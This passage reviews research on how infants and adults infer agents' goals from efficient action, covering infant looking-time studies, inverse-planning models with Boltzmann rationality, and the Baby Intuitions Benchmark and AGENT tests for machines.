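It is less clear how far infants apply the efficiency principle to agents who have behaved inefficiently. Neither Gergely and colleagues' control group nor the 11-month-olds in Stojnić and colleagues' study showed a clear expectation about such an agent. This matters for the theorem in the previous section because the efficiency principle is an assumption about the planner. If infants hold to it whatever they see, they always assume that everyone is competent, but if they abandon it after watching a wasteful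 agent, they can learn how competent each individual is.

The principle also seems to apply to choices between goals. *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which an agent could get the same outcome in two places, one easier to reach than the other. Infants aged 14 to 16 months looked more towards the easier one to reach.

### From effort to value

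The onlooker in the kitchen inferred from the woman's extra effort that she valued the red cup more. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants make the same kind of inference.

In the first of three experiments, a cartoon agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium barrier. To reach a second character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The agent approached and turned back equally often for each character, so infants could not work out its preference by counting. Both characters then stood on level ground at equal distances from the agent, which went to one of them. Infants looked longer when it chose the character it had made less effort to reach (28.4 seconds versus 21.8).

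However, a higher jump is also longer and faster, so the second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, with similar results (30.9 seconds against 27.1). In both experiments the agent had to go higher to reach the character it valued more, so the third used gaps of different widths. Infants first saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter. They again looked longer when the agent chose the character it valued less (23.1 seconds against 17.5). It's hard to find one visible feature that explains all three results. Liu and colleagues compared several computational models and found that only one with general notions of both cost and reward fitted these experiments and the earlier ones.

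The evidence is fairly thin. The three experiments come from one research group and include 80 infants. They tested only physical effort, so they do not show whether infants also consider risk or the mental effort of planning. They also do not show how the ability arises. Ten-month-olds cannot jump over trenches, but they have watched other people for months and have lifted their own arms against gravity, so experience could have contributed.

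### Innate or learned?

Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on several of these experiments, holds that infants start with core knowledge, a small set of abstract, evolved concepts that apply in any culture. According to Stojnić and colleagues, her account includes the ideas that agents cause things to happen, pursue goals efficiently and act on what they can perceive. If this is right, infants should expect efficient, goal-directed action before they can perform the actions they see, and should expect it even of unfamiliar agents, such as a ball with a face.

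Renée Baillargeon argues that infants start with an intuitive understanding of mental states. Her account predicts that they will take account of what an agent believes, even when the belief is false. Woodward argues that infants start with less and come to understand goals largely through their own actions. Her account predicts that they will understand reaching at about the time they learn to reach, and earlier if someone helps them do it.

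*What do infants understand of others' action?* (2014) takes a still leaner view, arguing that infants have no single capacity for understanding actions and that what researchers call action understanding is a mixture of mechanisms for association and prediction. An infant who has often seen hands close around toys could learn to expect this without any idea of a goal. Such learning could explain what infants expect of familiar actions, but it less easily explains their expectations about Liu and Spelke's low jump, which they had never seen the ball make.

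The clearest evidence that something is innate comes from newly hatched chicks, because experimenters can control everything the chicks see. In 2010, Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara showed chicks with no visual experience an animation in which one object moved by itself and struck another, which then moved. The chicks later preferred to approach the object that had moved by itself. A brain can therefore be ready at birth to respond to a sign of agency.

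But noticing an agent is much simpler than working out its goal. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, contrasts theories that rely on motion cues with his own view that infants judge whether an action is a sensible way to reach an outcome. The chick results support an innate response to motion cues but don't explain infants' sensitivity to efficiency.

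Similarly, human newborns prefer the exaggerated speech that adults use with babies, as Schuwerk and Rakoczy describe in a chapter on early social cognition. This preference would direct infants towards people and give them more opportunity to learn. It isn't evidence that infants understand what people are trying to do, and the preference may be partly learned, since babies hear voices before birth.

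Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for things and pick them up, so they provide a better test of the role of the infant's own actions. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed 152 of them people reaching for objects by direct or roundabout routes. When the person just picked up the object, the infants showed no strong preference for either route. When her touch changed the object, for instance by making it light up, they looked longer at the roundabout reach. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *What do infants know about actions they cannot yet perform?* (2019) presents this as evidence that infants understand reaching as a way of making things happen before they can do it themselves. Although they cannot have learned this from their own reaching, they could have learned it by watching adults for three months.

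### Sticky mittens

Researchers can also give infants experience of reaching before they would normally have it. They put sticky mittens on three-month-olds, so that an infant who swipes at a toy picks it up. Infants with this training looked longer when an actor changed the target of her reach, but infants without it did not (Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, 2026, *Exploring infant action processing*).

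This looks like strong support for Woodward's account, and studies of ordinary development seem consistent with it. Six-month-olds who grasp well are better at predicting where someone else's hand will go. However, *The sticky mittens paradigm* notes that most such findings are correlational. An infant who is ahead in grasping may also be ahead in attention and memory.

The mittens experiment has a different problem. Training gives infants practice at reaching, but it also repeatedly shows them that a toy moves when a hand touches it. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff note that this causal information might matter more than the practice. That would explain why three-month-olds without any training responded to efficiency when the person's touch had an obvious effect. Liu and Almeida (2022) review this apparent conflict in *Knowing before doing* and pool data from infants who could not yet reach.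 Training leads these infants to expect efficient reaches towards particular objects, but under some conditions they show the same expectations without it.

Eye-tracking does not settle whether infants rely on experience or on cues to predict the goal of an action. If they rely on experience, infants familiar with grasping should predict its goal without extra cues. If they rely on cues, younger infants should do better when the action has a striking effect. Adam and Elsner (2020) tested both predictions in *The impact of salient action effects*. Eleven-month-olds looked ahead to the goal with or without the effect, as both accounts would allow. Six-month-olds only followed the hand, and the effect did not help them. Yet infants of that age are surprised when a person changes her target. At six months, infants can apparently notice after an action that it didn't fit a goal, but cannot yet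 use the goal to predict the action in time.

Woo and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to reconcile the two sides. In Woodward's original display, three-month-olds respond much the same whether the person changes toys or places, which researchers had taken to mean that they see no goal at all. Woo and colleagues removed the ambiguity about whether the person was reaching for an object or a place. Some infants saw her reach for the same object wherever it was, and others saw her reach to the same place whatever was there. The infants then expected her to keep reaching for that object or place, though they could not yet reach for things themselves.

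On this evidence, very young infants are ready to find some consistent goal behind a reach, and they later assume that the goal is usually an object. They could learn that later assumption from acting or from watching others. The readiness to look for a goal is a better candidate for core knowledge, although nobody has tested it at birth. It would be a much weaker innate prior than Armstrong's complete module, but still a useful one, because an infant who thought anti-rational or indifferent agents were as likely as rational ones could not learn what a person wanted from a few reaches.

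### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants also judge agents by how they treat others. Infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. One character then helped it up and another hindered it. When infants later chose between the two, they preferred the helper. The result inspired much research on the origins of morality, but attempts to replicate it had mixed success.

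In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents ran the same experiment, following a plan they had registered in advance. The study was part of ManyBabies, a collaboration that tests whether well-known findings about infants can be repeated. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants and analysed the results of 567, who were between 5.5 and 10.5 months old. Only 49.34 per cent of those 567 preferred the helper, about what random choice would produce.

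The result is strong evidence against the original finding, at least for this experiment, but weaker evidence about whether infants attribute goals to others. To prefer the helper, an infant has to understand what the climber is trying to do, recognise that one character made it easier, and like that character more for it. Infants could fail at any of these steps, so they might understand the climber's goal but not care who helped.

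### False beliefs before the age of two

A false-belief task tests whether an observer expects someone to act on a belief the observer knows to be wrong. For example, a person puts a toy in a box and leaves, and someone else moves the toy while she is away. From about age four, children can usually say where she will look for it. But in the 2000s, several experiments that didn't ask children any questions seemed to show that much younger children understood false beliefs. In some, infants looked longer when a person acted against her belief. In others, children looked at the place where the person falsely believed the object was before she acted.

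Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) describe one explanation for the gap. Answering a direct question about what someone will do may leave a toddler with few mental resources for thinking about beliefs, whereas just watching takes much less effort. This explanation would support Baillargeon's account if the early results were sound.

Many findings that young children track false beliefs have not been replicated. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) cites Kulke and Rakoczy's survey of 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full replications. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), which involved some of the original researchers, also failed to reproduce the result of that influential experiment with two-year-olds. It concludes that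 the procedure does not reliably lead children to predict actions. If a child doesn't look ahead to where a person will act even when that person's belief is true, her gaze cannot show what she thinks about false beliefs.

A simpler ability might explain some of the successes. Powell and colleagues suggested that the tasks that replicate are those a child can solve by telling whether someone is knowledgeable or ignorant. In some experiments, a child who expects a knowledgeable person to find the toy, and has no expectation about an ignorant one, would seem to understand beliefs without representing any.

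*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, another ManyBabies project, tested this simpler ability in 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. A bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches all of this or is away when the mouse comes out of the tunnel and hides. The bear then enters the tunnel, and while it is out of sight, the experimenters measure how much each participant looks at the exit nearer the mouse.

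Someone who keeps track of what the bear knows should look more at that exit when the bear has seen the mouse move.

| | Share of looking at the exit nearer the mouse, bear knows | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The percentages are estimates from the statistical model that Zimmer reports. Adults behaved as predicted, but the toddlers' difference went the other way. It's hard to explain why toddlers would expect an ignorant bear to do better than a knowledgeable one. The toddlers had looked ahead to the correct exit in simpler trials, so they could at least predict where a bear with a clear goal would go. But the scene was complicated because the researchers wanted to reuse it later to study false beliefs, and a toddler might have lost track of what the bear had seen.

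Toddlers may show some understanding of knowledge in other ways. Zimmer found that 27-month-olds distinguished the verbs "know" and "think", and preferred to follow the speaker who claimed to know. This does not show an understanding that a person can act on a false belief. The current evidence leaves open whether children younger than this understand false beliefs at all.

### A standard for machines

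Infants expect agents to pursue objects rather than places and to take efficient routes, and both expectations are well enough established to use as a standard for machines. Researchers have found both with different displays and at several ages in the first year, and Stojnić and colleagues found both in two samples of 11-month-olds watching simple shapes. For ten-month-olds, it is reasonable to add the inference from an agent's effort to how much it values a goal, but a test that relies on this should allow for the smaller body of evidence. A machine should not be judged unlike an infant for failing to prefer helpers, or for having no firm expectation about an agent that has already wasted effort. For false beliefs, machines should be compared with children of about four or with adults.

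Even the well-established expectations do not give a target score for AI systems. On average, infants look about a quarter longer at the surprising event, but many show no difference or look longer at the unsurprising one. A machine that identified the implausible ending every time would agree with infants about what is surprising but would be far more consistent than they are.

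## How do assumptions about agents turn actions into inferred goals?

An observer who accepts the efficiency principle can predict which route an agent will take to a known goal. To infer an unknown goal, the observer applies the principle in reverse and asks which goal would make the observed route a sensible plan. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. It is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, but they use it mainly to explain the judgements people make about each other.

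Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the idea into a calculation. The observer starts with a prior probability for each goal. For each goal she then works out the likelihood, which is how probable the agent's actions would be if that were its goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

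The observer multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives her the probability of each goal after seeing the actions.

To calculate a likelihood, she needs an assumption about the planner. If she assumed that agents always take the best action, a single misstep would rule out the true goal. Baker and colleagues instead assume Boltzmann rationality, a model of choice in which better options are exponentially more likely:

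P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. When β is 1, an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. An agent with a very large β almost always takes the best option, and one with a β of 0 chooses at random. A negative β describes an anti-rational planner, which favours worse options.

### A choice between two fruits

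Suppose a woman has to take one of two fruits. Fruit A is three steps away and fruit B is six, and each step takes one unit of effort. An observer knows this but doesn't know how much she likes the fruits. Each fruit is worth either 2 or 8 to her, with equal odds, so there are four possible combinations with a prior probability of 0.25 each. The woman takes B.

If A is worth 2 and B is worth 8, she nets 2 − 3 = −1 from A and 8 − 6 = 2 from B. B is better by 3 units, so with β = 1, she chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.953. The other likelihoods come from the same calculation.

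| Worth of A | Worth of B | A minus effort | B minus effort | Likelihood of taking B | Probability after she takes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −4 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The priors are equal, so the observer can divide each likelihood by their total, about 1.05. After one choice, the probability that B is worth 8 and A is worth 2 rises from 0.25 to about 0.91.

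Much of this increase comes from the extra distance. If the fruits had been equally far away, the woman would have taken B half the time even if she liked both the same, so the probability would have risen only to about 0.50.

The increase also depends on the value of β that the observer assumes. With β at 0.1, the probability rises only to about a third. With β at 0, it stays at 0.25, because random choices carry no information about her tastes. With β at −1, it falls to about 0.02, and the most likely combination is now that A is worth 8 and B is worth 2. The woman takes the same six steps in every case, so these differences come from what the observer assumes about her.

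Observers who disagree about β can still agree about what the woman will do next. If the fruits are equally far away the next day, an observer who assumes a β of 1 expects her to take B again with a probability of 95 per cent, and an observer who assumes −1 puts the probability at 66 per cent. Both predict B, although the first infers that she likes it and the second that she dislikes it.

### What effort reveals

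The fruit example subtracts cost from reward, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' naive utility calculus does. Their formal model applies the Boltzmann rule to whole plans and lets an observer infer costs as well as rewards.

*The Naïve Utility Calculus* explains why some choices reveal more than others. Someone who makes a great effort to get a thing must value it highly, but someone who makes a small effort might value it a lot or only a little. If the woman had taken the nearer fruit, the probability that A was worth 8 and B was worth 2 would have risen only from 0.25 to 0.34, since she would usually take the nearer one even if she liked both equally. A refusal reveals more when the effort required is small. A person who won't cross the room for a biscuit probably doesn't want it, but a person who won't cross the city for one might want it quite a lot.

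Young children seem to reason like this. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed five-year-olds a puppet that chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, but cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each snack once, but the children judged that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, they chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

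Two-year-olds even took an agent's effort into account when judging its character. They watched one puppet get a toy to play music on its first try and another succeed only after several attempts. When both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the less competent one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

The same action can be explained by different combinations of costs and rewards. Someone who climbs a hill may put up with the climb for the view, or may enjoy climbing and not care about the view. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. An earlier paper on *The Naïve Utility Calculus* reports that a model that infers costs and rewards together fits people's judgements better than one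 that infers only goals.

### How closely inverse planning matches people

In the first of three experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 adults an animation of a dot moving through a simple maze. They said the dot was an alien heading for one of three marked places, and paused the animation at various points to ask how likely each goal was.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around the wall, viewers rated goal A, in the upper corner, nearly twice as likely as goal B, in the lower one. A dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The dot's latest moves fitted both goals equally well, so the viewers must have used the earlier part of its path.

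In a second experiment, viewers judged which goal the alien had earlier in its journey. In a third, they saw one or more complete journeys and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule of thumb. The figures are correlations with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

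| Assumption about goals | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There can be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb: the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version matches people very closely in each experiment, but which version is best varies. The rule of thumb does almost as well in the first two experiments, because most paths headed fairly clearly towards one goal. The evidence for inverse planning therefore comes mainly from harder cases, such as the walls with gaps and the third experiment.

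Baker and colleagues fitted β to the viewers' answers, and the best value was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. They suggest the value may have changed because they told viewers before the second experiment that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, and because the paths in the third were less erratic. People may therefore adjust how reliable they think an agent is. But all three values are positive, so the observer in the model always assumes the alien is trying to reach its goal. Other researchers choose β in advance. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes a model with β set at 0.5 for all four of its experiments and never fitted to people's behaviour.

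The third experiment also raised the problem that an observer can explain any path perfectly by supposing that the agent planned enough stops along the way. Baker and colleagues' model gives goals that include a stop a lower prior, so it infers a stop only when the alternative is a long series of accidental detours. If the alien passes through the same out-of-the-way spot from several starting points, a planned stop becomes the better explanation. This use of Occam's razor works because the model assumes one kind of planner when it compares goals, whereas in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem the planner is also unknown.

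### Beliefs about a missing food truck

The alien in the maze knows where everything is, but people often act on incomplete or false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to cover such beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, though that truck never appeared.

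To reach this conclusion, the model combines the prior with three assumptions about the student:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

Read from right to left, the three assumptions are that he sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, and acts to satisfy his desires with little effort, under the Boltzmann rule. He would have had no reason to look behind the building if he had wanted Korean food most, and he would have stayed there if he had wanted Lebanese food most.

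Sixteen adults judged 73 scenes of this kind. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. These correlations fell to 0.72 and −0.02 when the researchers removed the possibility of false beliefs from the model, and to 0.75 and 0.10 when they made walking effortless in the model. The second change shows how much people rely on effort to infer beliefs, since a detour suggests an expectation only if the walker would rather have avoided the extra walking.

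The figure of 0.91 for desires mainly reflects the model's success at distinguishing seven basic types of scene, because viewers' ratings of desires hardly varied within each type. The researchers also left out five of their original 78 scenes because no rational agent would have behaved as the student did. Those scenes might have shown what people infer when the assumption of rationality fails. A rule based only on movement, with weights fitted to the answers, predicted beliefs about as well as the full model (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62).

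A second experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, 176 people watched someone search for a favourite food cart and had to work out where three hidden carts were. The model had not been developed for this task, yet its answers correlated with people's at 0.91. The movement rule reached only 0.61, even with 48 weights fitted to the new task.

A rule based on patterns in behaviour is also of limited use for helping someone. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the example of an office worker, Harold, who uses the south door only when the Lebanese truck is on the south side. An observer can predict where he will go from the door he uses. But if Harold wrongly believes the truck is on the north side, a friend can't help by sending him out of the south door, because he will then turn north. A friend who realises his belief is the cause can suggest he look out of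 the south window.

These correlations don't show how people reach their judgements. The 2017 paper describes its model as an account of what people infer, and notes that they might make these inferences through quicker steps, such as estimating someone's desires first and then their beliefs.

### Agents who plan badly

A Boltzmann-rational agent errs only by taking a wrong step at random. It evaluates its options as if it had considered everything that could follow, but people often fail to think that far ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether observers account for this limited planning, using a game in which an agent tries to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once.

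In one scene, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors to the red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second door. The 18 viewers included in the analysis recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see it would fail. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the agent could reach without a key. Here the viewers were right, because the researchers had designed the scene around an agent that wanted the red gem.

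Alanqary and colleagues replaced the Boltzmann agent with one that plans a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. This approach came from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Across 16 scenes, the new model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87, higher than the Boltzmann model's. But the Boltzmann model matched people slightly better on simple slips, such as a few steps in the wrong direction. People seem to allow for several kinds of error, and a single β cannot represent them all.

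The agents in these studies have little or no body, so the studies leave out much of what makes real actions difficult. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, model an agent with arms and legs, measure the effort of a plan by the energy its movements use, and simulate gravity. The agent can therefore save effort by pulling out one block so that those above it drop into place. In an experiment with 60 people, the model's inferences about which structure someone was building and how they would build it closely matched people's. The model did better than rules based on distance and better than OpenAI's GPT-5, a vision-language model since overtaken by newer ones.

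Researchers have built Bayesian models for tests based on infant experiments. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines Bayesian modeling with a language model that proposes possible preferences.

### People's theory of action and people's actions

In most of these experiments, success means agreeing with other observers. The naive utility calculus describes people's intuitive theory of how people act, which could be wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that it "is not a scientific account of how people act". They compare it to intuitive physics, which is too simple but works well enough for everyday purposes. Early economists proposed the mathematics of utility as a theory of behaviour, but it fails to predict what people do in many economic settings.

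*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) draws the same distinction for engineers. A forward model describes how people make decisions, and an inverse model describes how people think others make them. An engineer who wants onlookers to understand a robot's movements needs an inverse model to predict what they will infer. If the robot has to work out what its owner wants, the engineer also needs a forward model of how the owner really decides.

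People's assumptions about simple movement may largely match how others actually move. Both papers by Baker and colleagues suggest that people have evolved to move through space efficiently and to expect others to do so, in which case their inferences about where someone is going will usually be true. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) illustrates how much a correct assumption can help. Its simulated agents take nearly the shortest route to their goals. A Boltzmann observer that had this information, and a record of where each agent had gone before, identified the goal 93.1 per cent of the time after seeing the whole path. A neural network without the information about routes did so 55.56 per cent of the time. The observer's assumption was correct because the researchers had built the agents to fit it.

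People may also apply the calculus to others who plan less well than it assumes. The 2017 paper suggests that psychologists' demonstrations of irrational choice are so striking because they contradict what we expect of ourselves and others. The mistake can affect how we treat each other. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that when a friend fails to do us a small favour, we may conclude that she doesn't care about helping us. But she may have wanted to help and planned her day badly. A machine that reasoned exactly as we do would misjudge her in the same way.

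## How were infant experiments turned into tests for machines?

Baker and colleagues designed their models to assume that agents act efficiently. A neural network that learns from video starts without this assumption, and researchers can't simply ask it whether it has learned to make it. Psychologists have the same problem with babies, so two research groups borrowed their method, violation of expectation. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned a series of infant experiments into thousands of short animations that can be shown to both infants and networks. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) did much the same in three dimensions and checked its animations against adults' judgements.

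### From looking time to prediction error

Each test in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark begins with eight familiarization videos, in which a simple shape, the agent, moves among walls and other shapes on a grid seen from above. A ninth video puts the agent in a slightly different situation and comes in two versions, one with an ending that is plausible given the first eight videos and one with an implausible ending. Infants who expect the plausible ending should look longer at the implausible one.

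For a network, prediction error stands in for looking time. At each frame of the ninth video, the network predicts either the next frame or the agent's next movement, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from what actually follows. If e(t) is the error at frame t, the network's surprise at the whole ending is

S = the largest value of e(t)

The network gets a pair of videos right if S is greater for the implausible ending. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs for each kind of test.

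The implausible ending usually looks more like the familiarization videos than the plausible one does. Infant researchers commonly use this design to guard against the effects of visual novelty, and it is even more useful with machines. Suppose an agent has gone to a red square on the left eight times, and the square then swaps places with a blue circle. If the agent goes left again, it repeats the familiar movement but reaches the wrong object. A network that had only memorised the path would rate this ending as less surprising than the other, and would score well below 50 per cent. The score can therefore show whether a network has failed and which shortcut it took.

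Networks need training in this environment before the test, so Gandhi and colleagues provide 28,000 background episodes. In 10,000 of them, an agent travels around walls to a single object. In another 10,000, an agent consistently chooses one of two objects right beside it. The other 8,000 introduce a change of agent, or a key that removes a barrier. No background episode combines a long journey with a choice between objects, as the tests do, so a network has to combine what it learned from different kinds of episode.

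Every agent in the background episodes behaves sensibly. If the training set also contained implausible endings, labelled as such, a network could learn to tell the two kinds apart by some visual peculiarity, without learning to predict how agents behave. But training only on sensible behaviour also gives the network a strong prior that agents plan efficiently. Because no agent wastes effort during training, the network has little basis for learning that some agents are less competent than others.

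### The six tasks of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

| Task | Familiarization videos | More surprising ending | Less surprising ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | An agent goes to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place each time | The objects have swapped, and the agent goes to the old place | The agent goes to its usual object in the new place |
| Multi-Agent | An agent goes to the same object wherever it is | The same agent goes to the other object | A new agent goes to the other object |
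| Inaccessible-Goal | An agent goes to the same object wherever it is | It goes to the other object although it could reach the usual one | It goes to the other object when walls enclose the usual one |
| Efficient-Agent | An agent takes the shortest route around walls | The walls have moved or gone, and it takes the old detour | It takes the new shortest route |
| Inefficient-Agent | An agent takes the same detours with no walls in the way | A previously efficient agent takes a detour | The wasteful agent takes a detour |
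| Instrumental-Action | An agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | The barrier no longer blocks the object, and it still fetches the key | It goes straight to the object |

The Goal-Directed Task closely follows Woodward's toy experiment, and the Efficient-Agent Task closely follows Gergely and colleagues' experiment with a jumping agent. The Multi-Agent Task extends the Goal-Directed Task to individual tastes. If the woman in the kitchen always takes the red cup, an onlooker should be surprised when she takes the blue one, but has no reason to be surprised when her guest does. The Inaccessible-Goal Task tests whether an observer recognises that an agent may settle for something else when it can't get what it wants. If the red cup is locked away, for example, the woman may take the blue one even though she still prefers the red.

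The correct answer in the Inefficient-Agent Task is less obvious. Gandhi and colleagues assume that a sensible observer has no firm expectation about an agent that has been wasteful from the start, and they cite Liu and Spelke's study of six-month-olds in support. Stojnić and colleagues, who include all four of the benchmark's creators, later cite the same study for the opposite view, that infants expect even a wasteful agent to become efficient when a new obstacle appears. The second reading fits Liu and Spelke's third experiment better. The infant study also used a different comparison, in which infants watched a single wasteful agent either keep taking detours or begin to move efficiently.

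The Instrumental-Action Task has three versions because a network could pass two of them by accident. In those two, the barrier is either gone or no longer blocks the object, so the agent doesn't need the key. A network that always predicts a direct path to the object will pass, because it will rate fetching the key as unexpected. In the third version, the agent fetches the key in both endings, but the barrier blocks the object in only one, so the network has to have learned what the key is for.

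### AGENT and its human ratings

AGENT contains 8,400 videos of a sphere, cone or cube moving through three-dimensional scenes with walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. Its four scenarios are each based on an infant experiment, and each has several versions to detect networks that rely on shortcuts.

One scenario concerns preferences between two objects, as in the Goal-Directed Task, but some versions put a harder obstacle in front of the preferred object. Another concerns efficiency. In its basic version, an obstacle disappears, and the surprising outcome is that the agent makes the same jump as before. A network could pass this by learning that agents jump when there is a wall, so other versions keep the wall but move it out of the way, make it smaller or put a door in it. In one version, the surprising outcome is that the agent goes straight through the wall, so a network that always expects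 the straightest path will fail.

The third scenario reverses the usual inference by having the observer infer the surroundings from the agent's action and goal, as one-year-olds did in the original experiment. The agent takes a curved path to a known goal while a screen hides the middle of the scene. The ending is plausible if the screen falls to reveal an obstacle that explains the detour. It is surprising if there is no obstacle, or only one that the agent could have passed more easily. In the fourth scenario, which Liu, Ullman and colleagues used with ten-month-olds, an agent makes more effort for one object than for another and then has to choose between them.

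To check that people agree with the intended answers, Shu and colleagues asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the endings were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used 240 test videos, a quarter of the total, and ten people rated each one. The average rating was higher for the surprising ending in every pair. Each adult saw only one ending of a pair, so Shu and colleagues also standardised everyone's ratings and compared individual ratings from different people. The surprising ending was rated higher in 91 per cent of these comparisons. The figure was lowest, at 82 per cent, for choices between objects that were equally easy to reach, where the agent's earlier efforts were the only clue to its preference.

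Shu and colleagues give two reasons for wanting machines to share human assumptions. First, the assumptions are a useful starting point for inferring what people find rewarding, and could reduce the data a machine needs. Second, a machine that works with people has to anticipate what they will infer, even if it has found a different theory that is also good. The second reason would hold even if people's assumptions were often false.

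AGENT's ratings come from adults, so they do not show how infants would respond to its videos. Researchers did eventually show the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's videos to infants.

### What the infants did

When Gandhi and colleagues published the benchmark, no infant had been tested on it. They had taken its correct answers from earlier experiments, most of which used live actors, puppets or more detailed animations. *Evaluating infants' reasoning about agents using the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* describes a pilot in which 11-month-olds watched two of the tasks, with 24 infants in each. The infants looked longer at the implausible ending in both tasks.

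Stojnić and colleagues then tested all six tasks with 58 infants, who were 11 months old on average and completed 288 sessions in total. They registered their plan in advance and ran the sessions over Zoom, asking caretakers to close their eyes to avoid influencing the infants. When the agent in a video reached an object, the last frame stayed on the screen for up to a minute while the infant kept looking.

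Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants tended to look equally long at both endings. Psychologists usually count values below .05 as evidence of a real difference.

| Task | Sessions | Ending that infants looked at longer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | 48 | Implausible | .049 |
| Efficient-Agent | 47 | Implausible | .008 |
| Inefficient-Agent | 49 | No clear difference | .119 |
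| Multi-Agent | 49 | Leaning towards the plausible one | .071 |
| Inaccessible-Goal | 47 | No clear difference | .891 |
| Instrumental-Action | 48 | No clear difference | .853 |

The Goal-Directed Task result would be weak evidence on its own. With six tasks, there is about a one in four chance that at least one p-value will fall below .05 by luck, and infants leaned almost as strongly in the wrong direction on the Multi-Agent Task. The Goal-Directed result is more believable because the pilot also found it (p = .040) and because it agrees with many earlier experiments on reaching. The evidence for the Efficient-Agent Task is stronger, and the pilot supports it too (p = .016). With all six tasks combined, infants did not look reliably longer at the implausible endings (p = .133).

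Stojnić and colleagues suggest explanations for the other four results, but they thought of them after seeing the data, so these explanations are hypotheses to test in new experiments. The most convincing one is for the Multi-Agent Task, where the new agent first appears in the ending that is supposed to be less surprising. Infants may have looked longer at that ending simply because the agent was new. Earlier studies that found infants could keep track of individual preferences showed the new person in both endings.

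For the Instrumental-Action Task, they suggest that infants did not understand what the key did. In earlier experiments, infants had watched familiar actions, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy closer, or had first used an unfamiliar tool themselves. In this task, the key was a triangle that made a green barrier vanish, an unfamiliar action that infants had no chance to try. Future versions could have objects change colour when the agent touches them, since such visible effects have helped younger infants.

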